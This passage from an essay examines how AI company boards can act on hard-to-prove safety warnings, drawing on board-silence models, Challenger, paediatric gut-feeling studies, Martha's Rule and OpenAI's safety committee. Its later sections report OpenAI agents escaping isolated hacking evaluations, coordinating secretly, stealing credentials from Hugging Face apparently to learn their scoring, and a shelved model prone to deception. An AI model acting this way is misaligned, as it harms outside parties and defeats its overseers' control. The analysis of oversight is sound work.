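A new chief executive can also threaten directors' seats. Bloxham recounts that after HP's board forced out Mark Hurd over ethics violations, his successor asked for volunteers to resign from the board so that he could rebuild it. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who voted to remove Altman lost their seats within a week.

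### How a board of worried directors can stay silent

Fear of retaliation can stop a board from acting even when every director privately wants to. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu model this in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*. In the model, directors discuss their private impressions before they vote, and a chief executive who keeps his job may punish those who spoke against him, for instance by leaving them off the next list of nominees.

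Suppose a board has five directors, and three votes remove the chief executive. At first, everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that he is bad at the job, and a replacement would carry the same risk. Each director's private impression is right 80% of the time. A director whose impression is that he is bad at the job should then raise that estimate to 63%.

Next she has to guess how many of her colleagues share her bad impression of him. Most of them probably do if he is bad, but few do if he is good and she is mistaken. Taking both possibilities into account, there is a 68% chance that at least two of the other four share it.

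Let m be that probability, G her gain if the board replaces him, and D the punishment she can expect if she speaks up and the board keeps him. She speaks if

m × G ≥ (1 − m) × D

If a bad chief executive would cost her $1 million through her shares, cutting the risk from 63% to 30% is worth about $330,000 to her. With m at 68%, she will speak only if D is at most about $710,000.

Suppose D is $1 million and all five directors have formed a bad impression. Each does the same calculation and decides that speaking is too risky. In the discussion they all say the chief executive is doing well, and they vote to keep him. If they had formed their impressions independently and then compared them, they would have put the chance that he was bad at more than 99%.

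Public news affects how each director weighs the decision, because it changes what they expect the other directors to do. Suppose the company's latest results correctly indicate the chief executive's ability 60% of the time.

| Latest results | Worried director's estimate that he is bad | Chance that enough colleagues agree | Largest punishment she will risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 68% | $0.71 million |
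| Good | 53% | 60% | $0.35 million |
| Bad | 72% | 75% | $1.27 million |

After good results, she still thinks he is much more likely to be bad than a replacement would be. But she is less sure her colleagues will join her, so a $0.5 million punishment, which she would have risked before, is now enough to keep her quiet. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu conclude that weak public information can make a board's decisions worse. At an AI company, most public news is about revenue and new products. It may reveal little about safety, but it can still convince a worried director that nobody will vote with her.

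They then add a second vote, held after much clearer news such as a collapse in the share price. If the punishment for a failed attempt is large compared with what directors lose by keeping a bad chief executive, the board always waits for that second vote. By then the directors have lost more money, but the clearer news lets each of them count on the others to vote for removal. A board can therefore wait for proof even if every director is already convinced. When the concern is a dangerous model, that proof could be an accident.

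It is only a model, but it fits Altman's attempt to have Toner removed and Sutskever's long wait for a board that might support him. As an employee, Sutskever also knew more about Altman than the outside directors did and had more to lose. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu find that a board can need some outsiders because insiders, who are better informed but more exposed, are more willing to speak if they expect less vulnerable colleagues to support them.

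Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's remedies mainly reduce what directors stand to lose if an attempt fails. A company can guarantee directors a fixed term, or let only independent directors choose nominees. They also suggest larger shareholdings, which have the drawback for safety concerns described earlier. Private written estimates should help too if the chief executive never sees who wrote what.

Early dismissals do not seem to be reckless. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu cite a 2011 study by Ertugrul and Krishnan, who found that companies that dismissed a chief executive before the share price had fallen did no worse afterwards than similar companies. But those boards chose when to act, and directors would also raise weaker concerns if speaking up became much safer.

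### When most concerns are unfounded

If few of the concerns a board hears are sound, even a fairly perceptive board will usually be wrong when it acts. Suppose that many boards together hear 1,000 concerns, and 50 of those concerns (5%) are sound. If the directors recognise and act on 80% of the sound concerns, but also act on 20% of the unfounded ones, they act on 40 sound concerns and 190 unfounded ones. Only 40 of their 230 actions, or about 17%, are justified.

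Whether that is acceptable depends on what they do. With the earlier figures, a short delay does 20 units of good if the concern is sound and 1 unit of harm if it isn't. Removing the chief executive does 80 units of good or 50 of harm. The last two columns of the table compare the result with never acting.

| How the boards act | Sound concerns acted on | Unfounded concerns acted on | Share justified | Net result of delays | Net result of removals |
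|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40 | 190 | 17% | +610 | −6,300 |
| They recognise every sound concern | 50 | 190 | 21% | +810 | −5,500 |
| They act on only 4% of unfounded concerns | 40 | 38 | 51% | +762 | +1,300 |
| They hold an inquiry first | 32 | 19 | 63% | +621 | +1,610 |

With the same judgement, directors do a lot of good if they delay releases but great harm if they remove people. Becoming better at spotting sound concerns hardly helps with removals, because the 190 mistaken removals remain. Rejecting more unfounded concerns helps far more. The last row assumes an inquiry that confirms 80% of sound concerns and wrongly confirms 10% of unfounded ones. The inquiry wrongly clears the chief executive in eight cases, on top of the ten sound concerns that the directors had already missed.

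The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 20% of concerns were sound, half of the original actions would be justified. Concerns that three directors formed separately probably prove sound more often than concerns that a single director heard from a rival of the chief executive. Before discussing the details of a concern, directors could ask how often concerns from similar sources have proved sound.

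Each false alarm also makes the next warning less credible. Suppose staff at first think their board is equally likely to be careful, with 60% of its actions justified, or jumpy, with only 17% justified. After three false alarms in a row, they should think there is about a 10% chance that the board is careful and a slightly more than 20% chance that its next action is justified, down from just under 40% at the start. If staff then resist that action, it will achieve less even when the concern is sound.

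A board can lose credibility this way even when it was right. If it delays a model, fixes a fault and releases the model safely, people outside the testing team see only a month's delay and no accident. The board should publish what the extra tests found whenever it can. It can also say in advance how confident it is. If directors announce that they think a fault is 20% likely and want a month to look for it, finding nothing is the most probable outcome and shouldn't embarrass them. This is much harder to do when accusing a chief executive of dishonesty, because few people would accept a public statement that the accusation is 20% likely to be true.

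Taylor suggests that if boards acted too readily, fewer talented people would want to be chief executive, and those who took the job might avoid risks. A safety-minded board may welcome some of that caution, but not if it makes chief executives guarded about what they tell the directors.

### When the feared harm is catastrophic

The examples so far assume a harm that the company could survive. Some people worry that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control, and harm on that scale makes precautions worthwhile at much lower probabilities. If a month's delay costs $10 million and the tests would prevent $10 billion of harm, the delay is worthwhile when the probability that the concern is correct exceeds 0.1%, so directors could have good reason to delay even if they think the concern is almost certainly unfounded.

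This argument is stronger because a catastrophe can't be undone, whereas a company that delays a safe model can still release it next month. Directors therefore can't rely on trial and error to correct a threshold for acting that is too high. Most of the victims would also be outside the company, so a board that counts only the company's losses will set its threshold too high.

The objection is that large imagined stakes can justify anything. If a director fears a harm worth $10 trillion and gives it a 1-in-100,000 chance, the expected loss is $100 million. Nobody can tell a 1-in-100,000 chance from a 1-in-10-million chance by introspection, and a hard-to-state concern comes with no data to correct the guess. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh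 the money. A faction on a board could use the same reasoning to demand whatever it already wanted.

People who want to release the model can use the formula too. They can say there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that the delay will hold back a medicine worth $10 trillion, or let a reckless competitor get ahead. The formula then gives no guidance, because each side can answer the other's figure with a larger one.

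This objection defeats arguments that rest only on the size of the harm, but it is much weaker against a concern that distinguishes one model from another. Someone who would assign the same probability of catastrophe to every new model has a reason to want stricter rules for all releases, but not to hold back one model in particular. An engineer who has supervised thirty training runs and felt uneasy about two of them does have such a reason, especially if the first of the two turned out to have a fault. Directors can ask anyone who raises a catastrophic risk what they would have expected to see if the model were safe, and whether they have seen it.

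Directors should also count the catastrophic risks of both acting and failing to act. These risks matter much more for a removal than for a delay. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, and keeping an untrustworthy chief executive makes one more likely by 2 percentage points. That adds 200 units to the benefit of a justified removal, raising it to 280. If the directors count only this risk, the threshold for removal falls from 38% to 15%. But removing a trustworthy chief executive could also be dangerous, since his successor may be less careful, or the staff may leave for a company with weaker safeguards. If that makes a catastrophe more likely by 1 percentage point, a mistaken removal does 150 units of harm instead of 50, and the threshold rises back to 35%.

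OpenAI's directors faced this problem in November 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire the entire staff. If the employees had accepted, people building some of the most advanced AI systems would have moved to a company that the nonprofit board did not control. Even directors who believed Altman was dangerous would have had to ask whether that move posed a greater danger than he did.

A short delay rarely carries a comparable risk, so catastrophic stakes lower the threshold for delaying almost as far as the simple argument implies. This holds only while the delay stays short. If a board renews the delay every month because the feared harm is so large, it has in effect cancelled the model, and each renewal gives competitors more time to overtake the company.

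## Must a warning be proved before it counts? Evidence from spaceflight and medicine

A board that holds back a model may never learn whether it was right, and boards seldom record the warnings they ignore. Spaceflight and medicine have better records of people raising alarms they could not prove, and of whether the danger was later found to be real. Demanding proof turns out to be a poor way to separate sound warnings from unfounded ones, because people can prove a danger only if they can measure it. But the records from medicine also show that most unproven alarms are false, so an organisation that listens to them needs a way to check them that takes little time or money.

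### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA that cold weather might cause this. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, published much of the testimony about that evening.

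The engineers had some evidence. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past the first O-ring in both boosters. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, had found the grease behind those O-rings "jet black". He also knew that cold stiffens rubber, and compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A stiffer seal would close the joint more slowly, and the backup seal might then fail too.

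Boisjoly did not know at what temperature the joint would fail. When people on the conference call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, though he and a colleague had been trying to get the measurements since October. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold launch had been much worse. This gave his colleagues a reason they could question, but a comparison of two flights couldn't prove he was right.

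Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, at first recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F or above. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer argued against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Then a senior manager asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching.

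Contractors normally had to show NASA that their equipment was ready to fly, and under that rule inconclusive data would have stopped the launch. Lund testified that he realised only days later that his company had spent that evening trying to prove the opposite: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved it, because some of the earlier seals had held. If a fault causes a disaster only some of the time, past successes will disprove any claim that it must.

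In the first call that evening, the engineers asked only to delay the launch until noon or the afternoon. If losing the shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as waiting a day, and waiting would have removed the danger, the action threshold for waiting was about 0.1%. The engineers' evidence surely justified a higher estimate of the risk than that. Mulloy's point about April was a fair objection to a permanent 53°F rule, which would have delayed launches by far more than a day, but NASA could have waited for a warmer day without adopting that rule.

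Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, considered the matter settled at their level and did not pass it on to the officials who made the final decision. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought the launch would probably not have gone ahead if these officials had heard the engineers' doubts clearly. That seems likely, although officials testifying after a disaster have a strong motive to say they would have stopped the launch.

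### The warning about ice

Another contractor, Rockwell International, raised a concern on the morning of Challenger's launch. Rockwell had built the orbiter, which carried the crew, and feared that ice on the launch tower would break loose and damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Its engineers had no experience of a launch in such conditions and could not predict where the ice would go. NASA's engineers calculated that the ice would miss the orbiter, and NASA went ahead with the launch. The Commission criticised NASA for apparently making Rockwell prove that the launch was unsafe, but found that the ice had not caused the accident.

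Within about twelve hours, NASA had demanded proof of two warnings, one that was sound and one that came to nothing, and neither company could provide it. It would have been more useful to ask what each company had seen that it would not expect to see before a safe launch. Thiokol could point to blackened grease from the coldest earlier flight. Rockwell had only its lack of experience with ice, which was a reason for caution but weaker evidence of danger.

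Rockwell also failed to make clear what it wanted. One of its vice presidents recalled telling NASA that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". The head of the division believed this meant no to a launch. NASA's programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, took it to mean that Rockwell saw a small extra risk but was not insisting on a delay. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous. People who cannot prove a danger can still state plainly what they want done about it.

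### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. It hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to NASA (2013). The foam broke open the wing's heat protection, and the shuttle disintegrated on its way back to Earth two weeks later, killing all seven people on board.

Engineers saw the strike on film soon after the launch but couldn't tell whether it had done any damage. People at NASA made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but NASA never got any. According to the journalist Tim Furniss, its bureaucracy prevented it from accepting a government mapping agency's offer to take some. Investigators counted at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, in a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduced.

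The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both the Challenger and Columbia inquiries, noticed "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia accident. Foam had hit shuttles before without destroying one, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. The Board found that this belief had "defeated" the engineers' concerns.

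NASA's inaction over Columbia is harder to defend than its decision to launch Challenger, because the Columbia engineers were asking only for a photograph, not for a cancellation or delay. The photograph might have supplied the proof. Managers are unlikely to get evidence of damage if they require it before they will look for damage. The Board's chairman said that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome, since finding the hole would not have repaired it. That reduces the expected benefit of the photographs, but taking them would have required few resources.

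### Doubted launches that went well

Investigators study disasters, so they mostly find warnings that were right. They seldom study launches that went well despite engineers' doubts, though there are probably many. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the failure rate of rockets at between 2% and 5%. Suppose the normal risk is 3% and an engineer's serious doubt means it is really 9%. The doubt is then very informative, but 91 of every 100 doubted launches will still succeed.

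NASA's managers made the opposite mistake and inferred too much from successes. After finding damage to a backup seal in 1985, NASA formally restricted further launches, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the restriction for six flights in a row before the Challenger disaster. Those six safe flights were only weak evidence that the risk was low, though they may have felt like proof that the seals were good enough. Six successes in a row would happen 83% of the time with a 3% risk of failure on each flight, and 57% of the time with a 9% risk.

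The Challenger and Columbia accidents show how an organisation can fail to act on a sound warning, but they do not show how often unproven warnings are sound. Measuring that requires a field in which people record every warning, including the mistaken ones.

### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

General practitioners see many children with minor infections and very few with dangerous ones. Sometimes a doctor feels that something is wrong even though the examination is reassuring. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2012) measured how often that feeling was right.

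A study in Flanders, Belgium, covered 3,890 children who saw a general practitioner or community paediatrician with a new illness. At the end of each consultation, before any further test results came back, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious on examination and, separately, any gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. Hospital records later showed that 21 of the children had a serious infection.

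| Children | Gut feeling, serious infection | Gut feeling, no serious infection | No gut feeling, serious infection | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,890 | 13 | 107 | 8 | 22.4 |
| The 3,369 who seemed only mildly ill | 2 | 44 | 4 | 25.5 |

The likelihood ratio compares how common the feeling was in children with and without a serious infection. Among children who seemed only mildly ill, doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six with a serious infection (33%) and 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%), which gives a ratio of 25.5. The feeling raised the probability of a serious infection from 0.2% to 4.4%. That makes it strong evidence, but 44 of the 46 children who prompted it had no serious infection. Because the estimate rests on only two correct warnings, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82.

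A doctor who required proof would have ignored all 46 feelings and missed both children. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommended that inexperienced doctors respond to such a feeling with a full and careful examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents about when to come back, rather than send every such child to hospital. Doctors did not always act on the feeling. They did not refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, although they had a gut feeling about four of those nine.

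Doctors could partly explain their gut feelings afterwards. A parent's belief that this illness was different from earlier ones was among the strongest triggers, though the researchers had told doctors that a parent's behaviour might prompt the feeling. Convulsions, weight loss and a child who didn't laugh made a gut feeling more likely. Experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings, probably because they had learned to recognise such signs consciously. Their feelings were no more accurate than those of junior doctors.

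Later studies are less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covered 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors who had a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and made more referrals. But once the researchers allowed for the child's other signs, the feeling did not predict whether the child would need to see a doctor again. The feeling may have added little to what the examination showed, or the extra treatment may have prevented some return visits.

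*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that a clinician's gut feeling was of limited value in an emergency department, especially when it came from a junior doctor. Its likelihood ratio for serious bacterial infection was only about 3. But 46 of the 162 feverish children there (28%) had such an infection, so by Bayes' rule a gut feeling in that department would be right about 55% of the time, far more often than in Flanders, where serious illness was rarer.

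### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills, aged 13, developed sepsis and died at King's College Hospital in London after serious failings in her care. The BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* recounts how her parents campaigned for the right to an urgent second opinion. Under Martha's Rule, hospitals in England now let families, patients and staff ask a different team for a rapid review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. A worried nurse can therefore ask for a review without waiting for the patient's measurements to confirm the concern.

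According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. About a third concerned acute deterioration, meaning the patient was rapidly getting worse.

| Who called | Calls | Share that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |

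The figures do not separate nurses from doctors and other staff, so they are only indirect evidence about nurses' worry. Staff may be right more often because they see many patients and know what is normal, or because they call only when they are fairly sure.

Of the calls, 574 led hospitals to move a deteriorating patient to intensive or more specialist care, and another 1,930 led to other changes in treatment. Together these are 19% of calls. The true share that changed care is probably higher, because many of the other calls were about problems such as late medication or delayed tests, and NHS England does not report whether care changed after those.

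Hospitals also use an early warning score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when a patient needs urgent attention. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 1,816 of those cases the score was too low to trigger a review, but 1,248 of these patients were then transferred or had their treatment changed. A hospital that responded only to the score would have missed them at that point. Staff might have noticed some of them soon afterwards, and NHS England warns against using the figures to compare the two methods.

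The government has since extended the rule to maternity services. *Martha's Rule to Expand Across England's A&Es* (Adamou, 2026) reports that every emergency department in England will have it by March 2028.

### What a company board can copy

Hospitals can tolerate many mistaken calls because a call leads only to a review. The number of calls is also manageable. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites received 1,180 calls, an average of between five and six each. A company board could let any employee ask for a short technical review, which is one of the smaller steps on the ladder described earlier. The same request should not trigger a drastic step, because most concerns may be unfounded.

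Under Martha's Rule, a different team does the review. Thiokol's warning instead went to the NASA managers who had argued against it, and they reported it to their superiors as resolved. A board can avoid this by choosing a reviewer who does not work for the manager responsible for the release. It should also ask anyone who raises a concern to say what they want done, so that nobody mistakes an objection for a comment, as NASA may have done with Rockwell.

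People also need to know that they can be wrong without suffering for it. Even when hospital staff made the calls, 40% did not concern acute deterioration, and NHS England classes these by the problem the reviewers found, such as poor communication. At NASA, when Thiokol's representative at the launch site kept objecting after his company had given in, officials told him it was not his concern. According to PBS (2003), the Columbia investigators concluded that NASA's culture depended on senior managers supporting junior staff who point out problems. A company can promise not to hold a mistaken warning about a model against anyone. That promise is harder to keep when the warning is about the chief executive because, unlike a doctor's worry about a child, it accuses a person.

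A company can also make an employee's unease one item on a checklist, so that nobody has to defend it alone. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule by which doctors can largely exclude serious infection in a child if they have no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child has no breathlessness, no temperature above 39.5°C and, between the ages of one and two and a half, no diarrhoea. In the original research, the rule caught 97% of serious infections. *How well do clinical prediction rules perform in identifying serious infections* tested it on other groups of children and found that it caught a smaller share, possibly because doctors' general impressions had to be used in place of gut feelings.

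Finally, the hospitals count results. For each warning about a model, a company could likewise record whether its standard tests had found anything, what the review found and what changed afterwards. After a few years, the board would have some idea of how much the tests miss.

The comparison with medicine is also weakest here. Hospitals usually learn within days whether a patient was seriously ill, and they receive thousands of calls. An AI company might receive twenty warnings a year about its models. If one in twenty were sound, the company would need 21 years to see as many real cases as the Flemish study's 21, which Van den Bruel and colleagues thought were too few for precise estimates. The models would also change so much in that time that the early cases would be a poor guide to the later ones. And even if a company releases a model and nothing goes wrong, the model may still have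 the fault that the warning described.

The engineer who thinks a model's answers seem rehearsed also has less experience of what is normal than a family doctor does. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that a doctor's gut feeling depends above all on knowing what is normal. A family doctor sees hundreds of mildly ill children, while the engineer has supervised thirty training runs, each of which may have produced a different kind of model.

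A company can create some of the missing feedback itself. Its testers could plant a fault in some copies of a model and ask engineers which copies seem wrong. If one engineer regularly picks out the altered copies, the board should give more weight to her unease about the next release. But testers can plant only faults they know how to create, so the exercise cannot show whether she would notice a new kind.

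## Do hard-to-state concerns reach the boards of AI companies?

Directors can consider an engineer's unease only if someone tells them about it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors learned what its executives thought of Altman because two executives spoke to the board privately. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors formal power over safety, and more is public about that committee than about similar arrangements at other AI companies. Several events in 2026 tested whether staff's worries reach the committee.

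### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety at OpenAI and can stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, left the committee that year. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The other three members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

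The committee's powers became part of a legal agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI needed regulators' consent to restructure. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". So if a model passes every test but an experienced engineer still distrusts it for reasons that are hard to state, the committee may hold it back.

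The committee's access to information is weaker than its power to act. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Under the memorandum, Kolter can attend the for-profit board's meetings and receives whatever that board receives about safety. But if managers never tell the for-profit board about a concern, the memorandum does not ensure that Kolter hears about it.

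In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever delayed a release. He said more under oath in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers who criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He also said that its questions had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that he recalled no pushback. The SSC evidently uses its power, but OpenAI has not said which models it delayed or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever acted on a worry that no test had confirmed.

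OpenAI has explained two other decisions in more detail. In August 2026 it slowed work on a model called Astra because, after internal tests, it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Unlike NASA before the Challenger launch, OpenAI did not wait for proof of danger. It released Astra in September, then confirmed later that month that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its instructions, according to Jackson (2026)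 in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Both decisions began with test results, so they reveal little about how OpenAI treats an engineer's unease. The SSC's part in them is unclear.

The committee may also lack people to investigate the concerns it hears. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any staff of its own. The Foundation could insist on staff, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to exclude staff for oversight.

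### Why Paul Christiano joined

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of people permanently losing control of AI very soon. Companies may soon automate AI research, and the resulting systems could improve one another within months. Developers also train AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, to earn as much reward as they can, and an agent trained this way might seek power or hide what it has done. He thinks most people could die if companies build superintelligent systems without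 better alignment, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

He puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these figures are his subjective beliefs and aren't based on a precise model. Giving numbers is a good way to state a concern that nobody can prove, because other directors can ask what would raise or lower his estimate. However, the figures cover the whole industry rather than any one model.

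Christiano can probably judge a technical worry better than most directors. If an engineer told him that a model's answers seemed rehearsed, he would know which questions to ask. But he too depends on someone bringing him the worry. His appointment seems to meet a condition in the memorandum, which gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. He attends the for-profit board's meetings as a non-voting observer. He wrote that the public should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but his presence on a committee with confidential proceedings does not give the public that evidence.

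### What staff noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in environments supposed to be sealed off from the internet and from one another. Not For Private Gain compiled this account from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
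|---|---|---|
| May | A team noticed agents from separate tests using an improvised message board | Nobody understood its significance |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | It repaired the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it | It realised that its own agents were responsible |
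| 21 July | | It announced this publicly |

OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, in which agents stole credentials and copied private code. METR found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

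The message board in May was the kind of warning that gets lost. Staff saw something odd and unprecedented, but nobody could say that it was dangerous. A company running thousands of agents presumably sees many oddities that come to nothing, so the team's failure to raise an alarm is understandable. Even so, somebody could easily have read the messages, which might have given the team concrete information instead of a vague worry.

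The events of 27 June and 4 July are harder to excuse. By then OpenAI had records of suspicious activity and a crashed server, and responders inside the company decided how seriously to take them. Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC heard about any of these signs before the break-in. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these evaluations, so directors could not have relied on them for a warning.

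A reporting rule would have helped more than a general invitation to share worries. OpenAI could require staff to tell the SSC within two days whenever supposedly isolated agents make contact with one another or with the internet. Staff would then not have to decide whether the contact was dangerous, which they could not have known in May.

OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company announced that it had paused training for two weeks and was adding more monitoring, which would increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20% on average. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to Sizov's Ukrainian-language report on Christiano's appointment (2026).

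### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, explaining that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

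Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists above them. The disagreement matters for concerns that consist of many small incidents. If the biology group sees a model conceal a mistake and the cybersecurity group sees it exceed its permissions, each group knows of only one minor incident, and someone has to connect the two. Constantin's original article argued that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more, while OpenAI says that Jain has one.

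Specialists inside each team may notice more than a separate group would. But if Jain is the only person who sees every report, the SSC depends heavily on what she decides to pass on. The committee could ask each team to send it a short monthly list of unexplained results, and compare the lists itself.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

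OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It later described a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of policy, but did not publish details. OpenAI also described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

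The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about a new technique that makes models harder to monitor. They also answer the accusations they had heard, one person at a time.

| Researcher | Accusation or reason given | Reply |
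|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting and had asked for its removal; when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Contact with people outside OpenAI | Senior staff knew of his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

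They added that there were rumours of a shared board-level memo, but that OpenAI had never raised this with them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing more confidential material, and Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen. The researchers have an obvious interest in protecting their reputations. But the dismissals can discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right. An engineer who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong cannot be sure that her own conversations are safe, and if she is cautious she will say less. OpenAI's employees made a similar complaint about the board in 2023.

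The letter also contains some evidence that staff can reach directors. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and top executives. That is encouraging, but it may only show that a senior researcher can reach a director when executives support his project. An engineer who doubts a release that executives want may not have the same access.

The SSC has not replied publicly. It could have a lawyer who does not work for management review the dismissals, and it could tell staff which conduct broke the rules without naming who did it. Neither step would require the committee to take the researchers' side.

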